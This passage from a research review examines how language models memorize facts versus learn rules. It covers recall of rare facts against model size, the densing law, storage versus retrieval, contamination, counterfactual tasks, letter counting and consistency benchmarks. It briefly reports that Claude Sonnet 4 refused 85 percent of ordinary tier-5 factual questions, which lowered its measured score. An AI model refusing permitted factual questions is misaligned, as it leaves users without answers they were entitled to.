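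### When the separation disappears

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, reproduced the separation in smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network preserved nearly all its accuracy on real photographs, but its accuracy on the noise images fell below 30 percent. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff would remove only the memorized images.

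The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labeled photographs, the high-curvature directions favored the true classes over the memorized errors. When they included the mislabeled photographs, the whole network no longer showed this separation, although some individual layers did. The cleanest separation therefore required knowing in advance which labels were wrong.

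They found a similar pattern in small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained too few rules, the transformers began to memorize them and got worse at inferring new ones. Deleting low-curvature directions from a feed-forward block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. Doing the same to an attention layer made the model worse at both. The network had memorized whole rules, so even something with a short description can be stored in the weights linked to memorization.

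Other researchers have looked for the division in a model's activity. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) takes the difference between a model's average activity on questions that need reasoning and its average activity on questions that need recall. This difference is a single direction, and the researchers propose that adding or removing activity along it shifts the model between reasoning and recall. But such a direction may only indicate which kind of question the model has received, and the same weights could still handle both reasoning and recall.

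*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that switching off components associated with recall reduced accuracy on facts but not on linguistic puzzles, and that switching off those associated with reasoning did the reverse. This is more direct evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts, but the study had only 30 questions of each kind. The researchers also chose the components by how much they contributed to each task, which made finding a difference more likely. Solving a puzzle and recalling a fact also differ in many ways, so the components could reflect the type of question or the form of the answer as much as whether the model had stored the answer.

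## Released models: recall of rare facts

Developers rarely disclose the text used to train released language models, so researchers can't control or count the facts in it as they can with invented biographies. Instead, they ask the models about facts of varying obscurity, then compare the scores with model size and with an outside measure of how often the facts appear in text.

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose strongly with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models were reliable only for popular entities, as Smith, Shock and colleagues recount in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026). Kandpal's group also found that in the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling of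 parameters added about the same number of points.

### Questions in seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, tests the same relationship on far more models. It uses 1,400 short factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy ones. Li based the harder ones on records of computer scientists and on Wikidata facts, such as the year a museum opened. The questions about scientists ask for the person's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to them, and a model that gives only the field gets half a mark. Li left out questions that a rule could answer, such as arithmetic on dates, and later discarded 89 others, nearly all because of ambiguous names.

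A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores, with no penalty for wrong answers. Li tested 93 openly released models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The fitted line is roughly

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 log10 N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 38 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, 54 percent for 70 billion and 69 percent for 700 billion.

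### How the design shapes the result

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Model that had to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
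| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The overall gain of 15.9 points is the average of the last column, so it depends on the mix of questions. A test of only tier 4 questions would show a gain of about 30 points, and a test of only tier 7 questions would show a gain of about 2.

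The spacing of the tiers also largely determines the slope in advance. If each sorting model answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it, the trillion-parameter model would answer four more of the seven tiers than the smallest model. It would score 57 points higher with roughly 2,000 times as many parameters. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to what Li measured.

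Li also dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller sorting model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This can mean that a question is ambiguous, but it can also mean that the smaller model had learned a fact the larger one hadn't. Removing questions of the second kind makes recall look more dependent on model size than it is. Five of the six sorting models were also among the 93 used to fit the line. Refitting it with one model left out at a time barely changed the result, but this doesn't correct for the influence those five had on which questions were chosen.

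Dozens of models from other developers fell close to the same line, which the test's design didn't guarantee. Size also predicts scores on SimpleQA, which Li had no part in designing. Among ten open models with published scores, size explained 90 percent of the variation on SimpleQA and 99 percent on Li's test. Recall of rare facts therefore depends strongly on size, though Li's test probably makes the relationship look closer than it is.

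Refusals complicate the comparison because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that has never seen the fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On tier 5, the older model refused 15 percent of the questions and the newer one refused 85 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 may have stored just as many facts, but the test can't show this. For models that refuse often, the scores are best read as lower limits on what they have stored.

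Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that this version subtracted marks for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot, so raising negative scores to zero increased their scores and made the line less steep, which inflated the size estimates for large models. Correcting the scoring and removing ambiguous questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet estimate the sizes of closed models reliably. The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

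### Total parameters or active ones

Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in Li's scores, while the parameters active for each token explained 41 percent. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity measurements on such models.

Sturb and LawrenceC caution that part of the gap is an artifact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much variation in anything else. Total parameters still did better, but by a much smaller margin, when Li's first version predicted the size of a model left out of the fit. The typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

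### A test of the "densing law"

Newer models often match the benchmark scores of older ones several times their size. According to the densing law, proposed in 2024, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If this applied to rare facts, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 points a month on Li's test, since a doubling of size corresponds to about 4.5 points in this analysis.

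Li fitted scores to size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the whole period, scores would have risen by about 42 points under the densing law, but the fitted rise was about 4 points and not significantly different from zero. Even at the top of the interval, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve only about every 14 months.

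The first version of the paper also found no gain, even though its scoring penalized wrong answers and so favored refusing over guessing. This is evidence against the possibility that newer models have stored more facts but refuse more questions, which would hide the gain. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the no-gain result in several ways, including comparing models only with others from the same developer or family, and it held up each time. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of facts, so Li's result limits the law's scope but does not refute it for the reasoning tests on which smaller models have improved.

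The result is what one would expect if arbitrary facts can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that the models are full. Developers may have kept giving rare facts a similar share of the training text. If so, models of a given size would learn about as many of them whether or not they had room for more.

### Mentions of the fact, not fame

Which facts a model recalls depends on more than its size. In Li's test, which covered 345 computer scientists, an average of 7 percent of models recognized each scientist with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 59 percent for those with at least 10,000. But citations and a related measure of research impact together explained only about 35 percent of the variation in recognition between scientists.

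Li suggests that recall depends on how often text states the particular fact. For obscure institutions and places, models did nearly as well on founding years as on names, at 26 and 30 percent. For prominent ones, they got 47 percent of the years and 73 percent of the names right. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also did better on founding years for academic journals, and worse for towns, than prominence would predict. Li had no direct count of mentions, so this explanation is an inference.

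A shared name can also make recall harder. After taking citations into account, Li found that models recognized 45 percent of scientists with distinctive names but only 23 percent of those with common East Asian names. Some of this gap may arise because the questions don't specify which of several people with the same name they are about.

### Scholarly references and an S-shaped curve

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service called SourceVerify scored how well each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier matched scholarly databases, and a language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic. The product of the two scores is the reference's quality, between 0 and 1.

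For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, none of them mixtures of experts, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the database OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. These are the formula's predictions for the most and least common topics:

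| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The formula explains 60 percent of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds 18. The total is lower than in Li's study partly because each score here is based on at most ten references, while Li averaged over more than a thousand questions. When Smith and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all topics, size alone explained 79 percent.

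In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. Most new papers on a topic introduce new facts, so S measures how much there is to learn as well as how often a model is trained on it. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that repeating a fact has little effect.

Larger models can recall less famous papers. Among the real references that Llama 3.1 produced, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, eight of them to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

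Scale improves recall slowly for the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

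The study is correlational, since nobody varied how often a topic appeared in training. The models could also give any references, so the sample may overrepresent the ones they recalled best. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, a service that checks whether references are real, and has a financial interest in it. The other four compared its verdicts with those of human raters, who agreed with it 94 percent of the time. The service sometimes failed to confirm real papers but never accepted an invented one.

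### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer in either study could mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but couldn't produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, without reasoning first. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled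 if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first. Rare facts were hard to recall even when stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the first group and 63.3 percent from the second.

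The unequal standards exaggerate these gaps. If a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others, it will pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99 percent of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66 percent. The passage may also help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

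Better evidence comes from letting the models reason before answering, which the researchers call thinking, under the same recall standard. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that had passed the storage test but failed the recall test, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of those that had failed both. Since each question concerns a single fact and requires no chain of steps, the simplest explanation is that thinking helps a model retrieve a fact it has stored.

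The models also had more trouble producing a connection when the question was reversed, although they could recognize it in both directions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74 percent when it was reversed. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models.

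Adding parameters improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, but the share that the models had stored and couldn't recall, even with thinking, grew to as much as 33 percent.

The finding that leading models have stored nearly everything applies only to Wikipedia. Developers have good reason to include even its rarely viewed pages in their training data. The best models scored between 22 and 28 percent on Li's hardest tier, which includes scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Some of those failures may also be failures to recall stored facts, but neither study's data can show how many.

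### Why thinking helps with a single fact

In Li's test, thinking raised the scores of 18 of the 30 models that could run with or without it. The average change was a gain of 2.3 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. Li attributes the losses mainly to more frequent refusals. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as one would expect if thinking helps models retrieve facts they have stored but can't supply missing ones.

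Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, while real reasoning raised it to 27.9 percent. Using the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens seem to give the model more computation to find the answer, but adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

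The content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For instance, it first gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one after seeing a list of the earlier kings.

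Errors in these intermediate facts can also lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions make both false intermediate facts and wrong answers more likely, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

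They also measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers was correct. Reasoning raised this chance for every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B in some cases. This measure is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than ordinary accuracy. If the answer is a year and 50 years are equally plausible, a model that guesses at random each time has an 87 percent chance of picking the right one at least once in 100 tries.

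Models don't necessarily use reasoning well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, though this instruction isn't needed for mathematics. Further training on factual questions also improved the models' access to stored knowledge.

### Scores in 2026

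Among models released by mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest average score in Li's main ranking, with 83.4 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 82.6 and Claude Fable 5 with 80.5. Li left the Gemini 3 models out of this ranking because Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped sort the questions. Scores fell steeply as the facts became more obscure. GPT-5.5 got 67 percent on tier 6, and no model got more than about 28 percent on tier 7. Li takes the low tier 7 scores as a sign that the models weren't looking up the answers.

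In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the new version and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The company also found that, at their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 percent of the time when it didn't know the answer, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent.

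How often a model guesses depends on its training as well as on what it has stored. In Li's three hardest tiers, at least 98 percent of GPT-4.1's failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. For the small versions of GPT-5, only 3 or 4 percent of failures were wrong answers.

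## Released models: errors on tasks that follow rules

A rule takes up the same space however many cases it covers, so a model can get better at following rules without getting larger. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in thousands of open models released between 2022 and early 2026. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent could beat. That score rose from about 3 to 94 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

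AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody could have looked up. In September 2026, OpenAI published formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November, Alpöge published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites both results but adds that the most advanced models still fail at some tasks that people find easy.

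A model may have learned many of the techniques in these proofs, but it could not have memorized the proofs. Solving an open problem is still weak evidence of reliability, because a proof checker can reject any number of attempts before one succeeds.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models were catching up with larger ones. They trained a series of reference models and estimated the score S that a reference model with N parameters would get, written S = f(N). They then defined a released model's capability density as

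density = f⁻¹(S) / N

where N is now the released model's own number of parameters and f⁻¹(S) is the number a reference model would need to match its score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

The reference models had at most about 800 million parameters, and most did no better than guessing on the benchmarks. The researchers therefore used these small models to predict the loss on correct answers, then used larger released models to convert that loss into a score.

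Among 29 open models, the highest density reached by a given date grew roughly as

ln(highest density) = 0.0073t + constant

where t is in days, so it doubled about every 95 days. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while two models from 2024 reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months in a later analysis of 51 models. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year.

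The densing law is mostly about reasoning, since four of its five benchmarks test logic, mathematics or programming, and only MMLU mainly tests knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no significant gain of this kind for rare facts.

The reference curve assumes one trillion tokens of training text, so a model trained on more text gets a higher density even if nothing else about it has improved. A rising density therefore doesn't mean that models need less training. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, the same number as training 195 billion parameters on one trillion tokens.

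### Separating the causes

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements shared across developers made compute 7.5 times as efficient. The compute required for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. These estimates mainly concern models that don't reason at length before answering.

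Having more parameters still helps on tasks that follow rules. By the end of the period Zhang and colleagues studied, the estimated effect of size was larger for MATH than for MMLU-Pro. But models with 13 billion parameters were already close to a perfect score on MATH, so larger models had little room to improve.

Post-training has helped more with rules than with knowledge. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best models with similar compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions.

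Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer without prescribing the steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compared the two methods on questions about what characters in stories think and want. The researchers then changed a detail in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", to change the right answer. In two comparisons, these changes lowered accuracy by 17.1 and 14.1 percentage points for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and by 7.9 and 4.7 for models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the models rely less on superficial clues.

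The effect of longer reasoning is easier to isolate, because researchers can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model. With no reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55.0 percent of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. It got 81.3 percent with a little reasoning and 83.8 percent with a lot.

Models also need training data for the particular skill, although general improvement can make up for some missing examples. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models trained with some or all of the examples of a skill removed. As the models improved in general, their gap to fully trained models widened by 0.22 logits for those trained on 30 percent of the examples and by 1.39 logits for those trained on none. For a model that would otherwise be right half the time, gaps of those sizes would lower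 accuracy to about 45 and 20 percent.

### Did models memorize the benchmarks?

A high benchmark score could also reflect contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Searching the data for identical phrases can miss reworded questions, which can also raise a model's score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that scores affected in this way are evidence only of shallow generalization. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have distorted their density estimates.

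Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February 2025. Models released before then could not have trained on its questions. The researchers fitted

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the contest, otherwise 0)

where MATH-500 is an older set of problems. If later models had memorized the contest, they would do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ would be positive. Among 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

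This is evidence against widespread memorization of AIME 2025, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. It also doesn't rule out memorization of MATH-500, which came out before all of these models. Any of them could have trained on it, and some of the rise to 94 percent on MATH may be memorization.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the objection more directly by tracing answers back to training documents. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. For each answer, they estimated the influence of every document x:

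influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log probability of the model's answer, L is the model's loss on the document, H describes the curvature of the training loss, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The formula estimates, without retraining the model, how much more likely the answer would become if the document counted slightly more in training.

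Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

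The answers to many of the arithmetic steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others as well, even though the numbers were different. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that gave the method for finding a slope, in code or equations. Eight documents accounted for all 51 appearances of the method in these lists. For factual questions, a document's influence on one answer mostly did not predict its influence on another.

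The 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the sample could have missed influential documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. Their method also ignores fine-tuning and treats the attention layers as fixed. The questions were easy, of types the models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, so the results don't show how models handle harder problems. The results are good evidence that a model can learn a method from some documents and apply it to new numbers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which pretraining on data generated by explicit algorithms improved particular reasoning skills.

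### Familiar rules in unfamiliar versions

Someone who understands addition can also add in base 7, where each column carries at 7 instead of 10, so 6 + 3 is written 12. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested whether models had learned general rules by comparing 11 familiar tasks with versions in which a usual assumption, such as base 10, no longer held. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 consistently did worse on the altered versions, as *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) recounts. But models that were better at the familiar version of a task were usually better at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can combine reasoning with recitation.

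Later models trained with reinforcement learning had the same weakness. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent when problems introduced rules that contradicted what it had learned, and the score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The models tended to rely on familiar facts instead of applying the new rule.

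Models make some of these errors because they don't reason carefully enough. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models usually worked straight through sums in bases other than 10 without checking their work. Starting the response with a word such as "Okay" encouraged them to reconsider their steps and improved performance by up to 60 percent. The models could therefore apply the unfamiliar rule more often than they usually did.

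Memorizing a problem can make an altered version harder to solve. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removed the trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the originals right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones.

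The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, the researchers tested the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the results may exaggerate the problem for models that reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected the change even without extended reasoning.

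The newest models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question or accept a false premise. These errors made up about 8 percent of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and fewer than 1 percent of all attempts. The exam contains many other kinds of question, so these figures don't show how often models would fail on altered riddles.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) is a longer test of how models handle unfamiliar rules. It contains 80 programming problems to be solved in deliberately odd languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best result was 11.2 percent, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, compared with 100 percent on the same problems in Python.

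Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run and correct their programs. GPT-5.4 then solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98 and 79 in Brainfuck, largely by writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code. When the researchers prohibited such generators, it solved only 29 of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Opus 4.6's total fell from 64 to 27.

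A Python generator can refer to each memory cell by name, while a model writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of its position through thousands of symbols. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand that failed. The model then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 bytes of working code.

Weaker models needed more than a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given one, but it solved 64 when given a library of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. Much of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out a long procedure without mistakes, which software can do for the model.

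### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that they receive the word as tokens, not letters.

The letters are not out of reach, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that

r's in a word = sum of the r's in each of its tokens

If "strawberry" is split into the tokens "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. A token's number in the vocabulary doesn't indicate its spelling, so the model must learn which letters each token contains, much as it learns arbitrary facts. But the vocabulary is finite, and a model that has stored the spellings needs only a simple rule to count letters in any word.

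*CharBench* (2025) found that models' accuracy at counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was divided into tokens. This suggests that models have trouble with the counting itself as well as with tokenization.

Testing random strings, as *SyntaxBench* (2026) does, can help separate use of the rule from memorized spellings. The comparison with English text isn't perfectly clean, because the random strings are not only less familiar but also split into shorter tokens. Their tokens average 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 in the English text, which gives the model more information about individual letters.

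By November 2025, leading models could count the r's in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples of slight variations, such as adding an extra r, that still caused errors. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the original question. A model trained that way could recall the answer as a stored fact without having learned to count letters.

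Models appear to have improved since then on more than that one question. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions in Humanity's First Exam, which include reversing and editing strings, 18 recent models averaged 98 percent on single tries.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also store a fact and fail to draw a simple inference from it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A". They called this the reversal curse.

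Swapping the two names in a true statement doesn't always give another true statement. "Ana is Ben's mother" implies "Ben is Ana's child", not "Ben is Ana's mother". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as using the correct inverse relation to get from the second name back to the first.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to test whether models fail to recall facts in reverse because they don't understand how relations such as "mother" and "child" are connected. It found that word order caused the failures. Most language models learn to predict what comes next, so a sentence that names Ana before Ben trains them to produce Ben from Ana, but not Ana from Ben. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.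 Diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right, are also less sensitive to word order.

The reversal curse is now much milder in leading models than its name suggests. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reversing the question lowered GPT-5's recall only modestly, and thinking first closed most of the gap. A model that thinks first may be able to list several people and check each one in the direction it learned the fact. This would work only if the list included the right person, so the gap could remain larger for obscure people.

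### Right once or right every time

Humanity's First Exam, by researchers at Google, measures how consistently models do simple tasks. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. People can answer the questions without specialist knowledge. For example, one task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

Each model attempted every question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four attempts picked at random would all be right is

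C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct attempts. A family's score is the product of this number over its four questions. A single mistake can be costly. A model that is right on 23 of its 24 attempts at a family has a single-try accuracy of 96 percent, but its family score is only 5/15, or 33 percent.

These are the results for the five best models, with separate family scores for two types of question:

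| Model | Right on a single try | Family score | Mathematical and algorithmic families | Vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The average family score is 85.8 percent. If errors were equally likely on every attempt, it would be only about 60 percent, since a family score requires 16 correct answers. The errors are concentrated on particular questions. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variation. A model can therefore have the general ability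 and still reliably fail on a particular case.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models' error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions. People also made mistakes, with individual raters getting 90.8 percent of the original questions right. Nobody measured how consistent the raters were over repeated attempts and variations of the questions.

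Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. This share is high partly because 58 percent of the exam's questions include a picture. But the best models also did worse on visual questions than on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while people found the visual questions easiest.

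Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. Counting follows a rule, but a model that fails to detect an object will get the wrong total even if it counts the others correctly. More reasoning can correct a counting mistake, but it may not recover the missing object.

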